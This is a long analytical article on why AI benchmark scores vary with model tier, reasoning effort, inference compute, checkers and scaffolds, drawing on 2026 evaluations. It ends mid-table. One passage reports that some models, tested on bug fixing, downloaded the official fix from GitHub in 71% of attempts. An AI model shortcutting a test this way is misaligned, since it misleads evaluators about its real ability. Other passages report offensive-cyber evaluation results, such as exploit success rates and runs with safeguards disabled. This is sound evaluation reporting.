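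The leads are real but fairly small, and they depend on what the index includes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index in October, it added coding and science tests and removed three older ones. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 while GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, which cut Opus 5.5's lead from five points to one. Sonnet 5.5's three-point lead over Fable 5.1 could have shrunk in the same way. Sonnet 5.5 also produced more output tokens per task than any model Artificial Analysis had tested before, so using it saves less money than its tier suggests.

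### The same label on different models

Labels such as "Small" describe a model's place in a range, and the whole range can move. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as its predecessor, Inkling Small. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares the two on version 5.0.1 of the index:

| | Inkling Small | Inkling 2 Small |
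|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 13 | 31 |
| Automating office workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | 5% | 46% |
| Real-world coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 5% | 25% |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 32% | 34% |
| Factual questions attempted | 77% | 53% |
| Output tokens per task | 37,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.20 | $1.18 |

The same model, Inkling Small, scored 13 on this version of the index and 40 on an earlier one. The new model's 18-point lead combines the effects of a larger network, different training and about four times as much output, and we can't separate those effects with these figures.

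The gains are very uneven. The share of factual questions answered correctly barely changed, even though the model more than doubled in size. But the new model declined many more questions. It got about 64% of the questions it attempted right (34 out of 53), compared with about 42% for the old model (32 out of 77). The new model may have more factual knowledge than its raw accuracy suggests, or it may only be better at declining questions it would get wrong.

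OpenAI has also changed which tier a name refers to. Sol was the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, but by November it was the name of the everyday model below Astra.

Version numbers are also a poor guide to training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it was getting more from extra post-training than from a larger pretraining run. Suppose one model takes 100 units of compute to pretrain and 2 to post-train, and its successor takes 30 and 20. The successor has had ten times as much post-training on about half the total compute. OpenAI hasn't published the real amounts, so Epoch's estimate is uncertain.

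### Reasoning effort

Even a model's full name and version number cover a range of scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* plots performance separately for each effort setting, which customers can change to suit the task. Gemini 4 Neon has four settings. Its index score of 61 comes from the highest, but the default is one step lower, so the score doesn't measure the performance customers get by default.

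A model's score can vary widely with its effort setting. At maximum effort, Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 on the index in September. Artificial Analysis later placed it, at medium effort, among models that score about the same as Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31. The index had moved to version 5.0.1 by then, so effort may not explain the whole gap of about 25 points. Opus 5.5 scored 58 both before and after the move to version 5, which suggests that the new version doesn't account for most of the gap. But some weaker models' scores did fall with that change, and Sonnet 5.5's score at medium effort may have fallen too.

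Two systems with similar totals can also have different strengths. Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort scored 11% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 30% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Inkling 2 Small scored 25% on the first and 13% on the second.

A higher effort setting usually helps, but it can lower a score. On FrontierCode, Opus 5 did worse at its maximum setting than at a lower one. A developer of the test told The Decoder that this was expected, because the test penalises unnecessary changes to the code as well as errors. In one example, Opus 5 fixed a problem at its lowest setting by changing a single character. At a much higher setting, it solved the same problem but also rewrote 34 lines around it. Whether the second result is worse depends on whether the user wanted the rewrite.

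### How often the higher tier wins

Still, tiers are not arbitrary. If they carry information about ability, the higher-tier model should usually score higher when a developer sells two models at around the same time. The table below lists eight such pairs. The GPT-5.6 scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and "index" means the Intelligence Index.

| Higher tier | Lower tier | Test | Scores |
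|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | Index, July | 59 and 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | Index, July | 55 and 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Index, version 4.3 | 50 and 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Index, version 4.3 | 53 and 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Index, versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 | 53 and 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Index, September | 58 and 56 |
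| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Index, version 5 | 57 and 55 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Neon | GDPx | 10.9% and 10.1% |

The higher-tier model does better in six of the eight pairs. In both exceptions, the lower-tier model was newer. Neon is also newer than Carbon. It is slightly behind on GDPx but, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, slightly ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Eight pairs are too few for a reliable rate, and several share a model, but they suggest that tier order tends to hold among models released together and that a few months of progress can reverse it.

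Version numbers don't always show which models belong together. For example, Fable 5.2 is newer than Opus 5.5, so the release date is a more reliable guide.

Most of the leads in the table are small. Carbon's lead over Neon on GDPx is equivalent to fewer than two of the 206 tasks. The advantage of a higher tier can be much larger on especially difficult work, and cybersecurity gives the clearest example. In one of Anthropic's tests, models looked for new flaws in open-source software and tried to exploit them. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 found flaws at almost the same rate, in 78.7% and 79.4% of trials. But Mythos took full control of the program on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on only 4. When both models started from known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos built a working exploit in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%. Testers who only measured how often the models found flaws would have seen no difference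 between the tiers. (Whether much smaller models can match Mythos at finding flaws is a separate dispute.)

Two months later, the gap between the tiers had narrowed. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. But according to a footnote cited by Mediasat, the two were roughly level on Anthropic's other tests of finding vulnerabilities.

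GDPx gives some support to the idea that flagships stand out most on hard problems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, while Carbon and Neon scored about 10 to 11%. Kan and colleagues argue that many users underrate Astra and Fable because those users' tasks aren't hard enough to show the difference. That is plausible, but the gap may reflect differences between developers as well as tiers, since Carbon is also a top-tier model.

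The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of hard task. Kan and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, although it ranks first overall. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost, with both models at maximum effort.

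## How much does inference compute change the result?

An effort setting controls only one way of spending inference compute. There are four common ways:

1. Longer reasoning. The model writes more working before it answers.
2. Longer trajectories. A trajectory is one whole attempt at a task, with all its reasoning, tool calls and results. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long attempt the scaffold replaces the earlier parts with a summary.
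3. Repeated submission. The model hands in an answer, keeps working in the same trajectory and hands in another.
4. Parallel attempts. The model starts the task several times from scratch, and a selector picks one of the answers. The selector can be a majority vote, a set of software tests or a model acting as judge.

The first three are serial, so later work can build on earlier work. Parallel attempts can't build on each other, but an early mistake in one doesn't spoil the others.

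Longer reasoning tends to give diminishing returns. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters, mainly on 60 AIME problems. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The first doubling added 8.7 points, and the second added 7.3 with twice as many extra tokens.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

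Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If it makes 50 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

Now suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and no chance on the other half. Its average is still 5%. With fifty attempts per task, it solves almost all of the first half (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ is about 99.5%) and none of the second, for a total of about 50%.

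| Attempts per task | 5% chance on every task | 10% on half, 0% on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all tasks, where p is the model's chance of solving each one in a single attempt. Testers therefore can't predict the result of many attempts from the average single-attempt score alone. They need a success rate for each task, which takes repeated runs. Ten runs per task would often be too few to tell a 5% chance from no chance, because a model with a 5% chance fails all ten about 60% of the time.

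Training can also improve a model's performance on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves in 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting pass@k for values of k from 1 to 256.

### Why a checker matters

Pass@k is also called coverage. To turn coverage into correct answers, someone has to pick the right answer out of all the attempts. A majority vote doesn't always do this. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

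In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) eventually passed 95%, but majority voting and reward models (networks trained to score answers) stopped improving before 100 samples. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on a hard set of geometry problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

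A few fields have good checkers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists test suites for code, proof assistants for proofs, and answer keys for numerical problems, but a wrong program can still pass a finite set of tests.

Even a small error rate in the checker matters if there are many attempts. Suppose the model with a 5% chance on every task is paired with a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 4.75% chance (0.95 × 5%) of producing a wrong one that passes, so only about 51% of accepted answers are right. Someone who submits the first accepted answer would succeed about 51% of the time with 50 attempts, instead of 92% with a perfect checker. With five attempts, the checker's errors only lower the success rate from 23% to 21%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives this pattern more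 generally, and points out that asking the same judge again doesn't help much, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again.

### Larger budgets on seven tests

The inference-compute study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers all of these methods except longer reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests. They also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The study covers 12 models in total, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were run on all seven tests.

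Each model ran each task five times in each condition. Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, to 100 million on The Last Ones. The scaffold summarised earlier history once it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but a separate model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row were essentially the same.

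The team compared results with and without feedback on the five main tests. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. With feedback, it received a mark of correct or incorrect (or a score, on HealthBench), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity tests always included feedback.

The table shows the average gain across models, in percentage points, from raising the budget above the level that published evaluations typically use. The ± figures show the spread.

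| Test | Typical budget | Tested budget | Overall gain | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.4 ± 12.8 | 11.9 ± 10.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 8.3 ± 7.5 | 15.5 ± 12.3 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
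| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |

On the two tests with the largest gains, the spread is almost as large as the average, so adding 12 points to a particular model's score is not a reliable way to correct for a small budget. The FrontierMath figure is especially uncertain because the team used only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, and some newer models may have seen those problems in training.

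The gains also come from very different increases in budget. The budget rose 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam but only 37% for TerminalBench. Converted to a tenfold increase in budget, the gains are about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. This conversion is rough, particularly for TerminalBench, but it suggests that extra compute helps on TerminalBench too, and that its gain in the table is small mainly because typical budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* supports this reading, reporting that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%.

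All of these results come from one simple scaffold. A flat curve shows that this scaffold couldn't use more tokens productively, but a better one might. HealthBench is the clearest case of a flat curve, and McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the grader didn't score better answers higher or the scaffold didn't suit the task.

### Is the curve still rising?

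A score from a single compute budget is one point on a curve of score against inference compute. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

To test for this, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the gain per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the curve. They subtracted the score at half the largest budget from the score at the largest budget, then divided by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.30. They called the curve flat if the result was below 1 point. For example, if a score rises from 60.0% to 60.6% between 5 million and 10 million tokens, the gain is 0.6 / 0.30, or 2 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is still rising. This rule is a convention rather than a statistical test, and a curve can flatten briefly before rising again.

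By this measure, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench and for all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks. HealthBench scores flattened for every model within the typical 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, scores flattened early for the two oldest models but generally kept rising for the later ones.

Two models' performance on The Last Ones levelled off as inference compute increased, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little left to do, and only the height of the curve distinguishes the two cases.

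AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates on hacking tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. One run is affordable, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

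One way to choose a token budget is by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high at small budgets, because very short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants the work done cheaply. A safety tester may need a larger one, because a determined attacker might pay well above that minimum.

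### Why small budgets can understate newer models more

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from one model generation to the next into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two trajectories. Reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on each test, for a task of average difficulty.

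| Test | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

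Small token budgets become more misleading as models improve, because the newly solvable tasks are often long. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose with the time a skilled human would take, as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which barely changes an older model's score if it would have failed them anyway, but lowers the score of a newer model that could have solved them.

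Greater efficiency works in the other direction, because a model that needs a quarter of the tokens gets further on the same budget. The net effect differs between tests. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had started to succeed. There was little or no such trend on the other three tests.

When more inference compute helps, it can help a lot. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model's time horizon at 80% success rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the trend across models steeper, though AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

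### Several answers in one attempt

Letting models submit more than once improved scores on all five main tests, by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Each gain is the difference between the scores of the first submission and the best one.

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It took 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the gain, compared with about three on FrontierMath and HealthBench. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, so models couldn't work through the options, but being told that a dozen answers are wrong still helps a lot. Real users can give such feedback only if they have a way to check the answer.

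The scoring rule has a similar problem even without feedback. A trajectory got full credit if any of its submissions was correct, which overstates the performance of a system that can't tell which one is right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered solve rates on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, and there was none on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had found it. A small pilot suggested that using a model to choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some tests.

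### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with a fixed token budget can run one long trajectory or split the tokens between several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one trajectory with ten, each with a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any trajectory solved it.

| Test | One trajectory | Ten trajectories | Total budget at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
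| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

Splitting the budget helps only if each part is large enough for the model to make real progress. A model can answer an exam question in a few thousand tokens, but it may need millions to explore a software project, change the code and test the result. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short trajectories than with one long one.

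The HealthBench gain is probably too high. A model graded the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger judges by almost zero on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of a simple average, but the best of ten scores is more likely to be one that the grader overrated. This is less of a problem for Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

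No single method of scaling inference compute seems to be best in all cases. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods on eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The best choice depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget.

### Trading model size for inference compute

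If extra attempts help this much, a developer might do better to train a smaller model and run it for longer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, worked out the exchange rate. Suppose that a larger model has M times as many parameters as a smaller one and both train on the same data. With the usual estimates of 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token the model generates, the total compute is equal if the smaller model's inference compute is multiplied by:

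M + 3(M − 1) × (training tokens / inference tokens)

The first M is there because each token costs M times less on the smaller model. The rest is what the developer saved on training, spread over all the tokens the model will ever generate. Snell and colleagues compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger. With M = 14, the formula gives:

| Inference tokens per training token | Inference compute for the smaller model |
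|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as much |
| 0.79 | 63 times as much |
| 22 | 16 times as much |

A model that answers few questions can therefore use far more compute on each one. On school competition mathematics, the smaller model with extra compute generally did better on easy and medium questions, or when the developer expected to run it little, while the larger model did better on hard questions and under heavy use. Extra inference compute barely helped the smaller model on the hardest questions, as we would expect if its chance of success on each attempt was close to zero, because repeated attempts would then add little.

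The way a model uses the extra compute also matters. Easy questions benefited most from serial revision, and hard ones from a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. Snell and colleagues had to train the model to revise its answers, and even then later revisions made about 38% of correct answers wrong when no selector chose among them. They also didn't count the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question, so the real saving would have been smaller.

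For a user choosing between two existing models, only the running costs matter, because the training cost is already spent. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. One attempt by the large model would then cost as much as 10 to 30 attempts by the small one. To match a large model that succeeds 90% of the time, the small model would need about a 21% chance of success per attempt with 10 attempts, or 7% with 30. These figures assume that a checker always recognizes a correct answer and that the small model has the same chance on every task, so the real requirement is higher.

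### When the small model wins

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when it used a search method chosen to suit the model and the problem. The small model also used a process reward model, a separate network that scores each step of a solution, so the whole system had more than 1 billion parameters. A user without a good reward model for their own task shouldn't expect the same result.

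Other comparisons favour the larger model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The smaller model stayed below the larger one's ordinary score of 64.3%, even in set-ups that used more compute. Both models ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have hurt the smaller one more.

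*Kinetics* (2025) argues that earlier work overestimated the efficiency of small models. The usual estimate of 2 operations per parameter leaves out the compute used to attend to earlier tokens, which grows as the answer gets longer. When this compute was included, moving to a larger model was better than adding attempts for models below about 14 billion parameters.

A small model may also use more tokens than a large one. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found little sign of this within one model family, where larger models solved harder problems with about as many tokens. Agent work can be different. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), a small observational study, a low-cost Qwen model running on a local computer used so many tokens that its two reported sessions would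 have cost $41 and $179 at hosted prices. The leading models scored far higher at a median cost of about $3.60. Two sessions can't establish a general rate, but they show how repeated failures can cancel out the savings from a low price per token.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares, with costs in dollars, five cheaper models given extra attempts or revisions against a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the strongest of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the cost per task. The last column uses whichever method of adding compute worked best.

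| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one answer | Flash, one answer | Flash with extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (100) | 93% for $0.03 | 99% for $0.01 | 99% for $0.03 |
| Mathematics (60) | 95% for $0.10 | 77% for $0.05 | 87% for $0.18 |
| App workflows (160) | 93% for $0.10 | 49% for $0.02 | 51% for $0.02 |
| Command-line work (30) | 43% for $1.93 | 10% for $0.31 | 10% for $0.36 |

Flash won on programming without any extra compute, so that result reflects the model and its training rather than the number of attempts. GPT-OSS-120B is a better example of trading compute for accuracy. Its programming score rose from 91% to 97% with two attempts, which put it ahead of Opus 5.5 at nearly twice the cost. In mathematics, extra attempts closed about half of Flash's gap with Opus but made Flash more expensive overall. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half the regular price, Flash would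 be slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. Price is only a rough stand-in for model size here.

Choosing badly among the answers could lower accuracy by more than the extra attempts raised it. On programming problems, making two attempts and choosing between them using the problem's example tests never did worse than making one. But when the model generated three programs and judged them itself, average accuracy was 8.6 points lower than with a single answer. Much of the loss came from runs in which the judge failed to name a usable program. Keeping the first available program in those runs turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points, without extra compute.

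Repeated attempts are harder to use in app workflows and command-line work because an action can change the environment permanently. Yang and colleagues therefore let the models draft several plans but carry out only one. In a system that could be reset, six full attempts by Flash at the command-line tasks would cost about as much as one by Opus 5.5. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success on every task, and a perfect checker picked out any success, Flash would solve about 47% of the tasks, slightly above Opus's 43%. If Flash's three successes instead came from three easy tasks and it had no chance on the other 27, it would stay at 10%.

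## How much do tools and scaffolds change the result?

Extra tokens help only if the scaffold lets the model use them well. As *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes, the scaffold controls what the model sees, how its actions run and when the attempt ends.

### One task in two scaffolds

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of a museum's monthly visitor numbers and asks how much the yearly total rose between the year the current director took office and the year after. The simplest common scaffold for a task like this is ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again:

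1. The scaffold sends the model the question and a list of tools, here a web search and a Python interpreter.
2. The model can only write text, so it writes a search request. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the conversation.
3. The results include an announcement of the director's appointment, dated November 2016. The model takes 2016 as the starting year and writes a short program to add up the monthly figures. The scaffold runs it and returns 412,000 visitors for 2016 and 430,000 for 2017.
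4. The model answers 4.4%, and the loop ends.

This is wrong, because the director didn't take office until March 2017. The right comparison is between 430,000 visitors in 2017 and 473,000 in 2018, a rise of 10.0%.

A planner-actor-rater scaffold gives the model three roles. The planner has no tools and writes a list of steps, such as finding the date the director took office. The actor carries out the steps with the tools and submits an answer. The rater checks the answer against the question and either accepts it or sends it back with a reason. For example, if the actor submits 4.4%, the rater may send it back because the announcement gives only the date the director was appointed, not the date the director took office. The planner then revises the plan, and the actor looks for the missing date.

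In this example, the search supplies outside information, Python does exact arithmetic, the conversation history serves as memory, and the rater checks for errors. A ReAct loop can also catch some errors, since the model can read an error message and try again, but nothing makes it review an answer that looks fine. The rater is usually the same model with different instructions, so it may misread the announcement in the same way.

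### Tools in place of knowledge and skill

A search tool should help small models most with obscure facts, which they have little room to store. With search, a model needs to know only what to look for and how to recognise the answer. It can sometimes find the whole solution. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave several models software bugs to fix and left web access on. The DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs because they wanted to measure programming ability.

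A model with access to information may not use it well. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. One of them, Qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 94% of cases correctly with a scaffold that included a reviewer, but only 82% when it had to search for the bank's policy.

Code can also replace a skill that a small model lacks. BigToM is a set of short stories, generated from templates, with two-choice questions about what a character believes, wants or will do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini got 50% of these questions right on its own, no better than guessing, and 100% with scaffolds written by the stronger GPT-5.5. The answers depend largely on whether the character saw something change, and a program can often work that out from the wording of the story, so the score rose without the small model learning anything new.

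### Gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA

The planner-actor-rater scaffold above follows a design in Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace compared that design with ReAct and with a plan-then-execute scaffold, in which the model writes one plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation. Five models attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times each.

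The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1, all attempts | Level 1, without the defect | Level 2, all attempts | Level 2, without the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

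The defect arose when Anthropic's web-fetching tool began to return an error code that the client software didn't recognise. It spoiled 314 attempts, all by Anthropic models in the two scaffolds with a planning step. Counting these attempts as failures understates those scaffolds' advantage, while leaving them out probably overstates it, because the defect tended to occur in long attempts, which may have been on harder questions. The best estimate of the planner-actor-rater scaffold's advantage over ReAct for Opus at Level 2 is therefore between 14 and 28 points. The lower figure counts every spoiled attempt as a failure and has a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 22 points.

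Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the spoiled attempts excluded, this holds for Anthropic's three tiers at Level 1, where the gap falls from 25 to 13 to 3 points. It doesn't hold at Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap of all.

The cause of the gaps is harder to identify because the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds both had a simpler search tool and a text editor, so only they can be compared cleanly. Across all Level 2 attempts, the planner-actor-rater scaffold was 20 points better than plan-then-execute for Haiku and 11 points worse for Gemini. For Opus the difference was 4 points, so much of its 28-point gap may come from the tools rather than the planning or rating.

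Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to control costs. A model that reasons before it acts can do some of its own planning and checking, so these scaffolds might help less when people use the models normally, with reasoning on.

The planning scaffolds seemed to help models recover from mistakes. At Level 2, when a tool call failed partway through an attempt, models still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with plan-then-execute. Plan-then-execute has no rater, so the rater can't be the main reason for the improvement. Having a written plan to return to may matter more, though Starace didn't test this.

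### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 gives a clearer case, because the two scaffolds differ mainly in memory. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, with only its own notes to rely on, came from the Standard scaffold. Its best score, 99.9%, came from the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own methods of managing the conversation, at a lower effort setting. ARC Prize also published results at matching settings, including these:

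| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At equal effort, the scaffold changed the score by 36 to 81 points, and the better result was also cheaper. Astra scored higher with no reasoning and good memory than with maximum reasoning and poor memory. The percentages reflect how few actions the model needed compared with people, not the share of games it solved.

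OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official scaffold lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same pattern.

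The Standard scaffold tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, under the same conditions for every developer. The Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use the model, so neither score is simply the correct one. But it is a mistake to compare scores from different scaffolds. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

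### Small differences in programming

Given these results, we might expect commercial coding products to do much better than a basic loop. In February 2026, METR compared two of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds is a plain ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose actions, and several raters choose among them.

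METR compared the time horizons that models reached with different scaffolds, and used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results, to see how often the ranking changed. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, METR's scaffold, in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

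The comparison favoured METR's scaffolds in one respect. METR's preliminary tests suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and each product was compared with the scaffold that seemed better for its model. Claude Code and Codex are also built for people who check in during the work, whereas METR's tasks ran unattended. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though no user was present.

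Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. They submitted the paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, to a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus solved | MiniMax M2.5 solved | Tokens per solved task (Qwen) | Tokens per solved task (MiniMax) |
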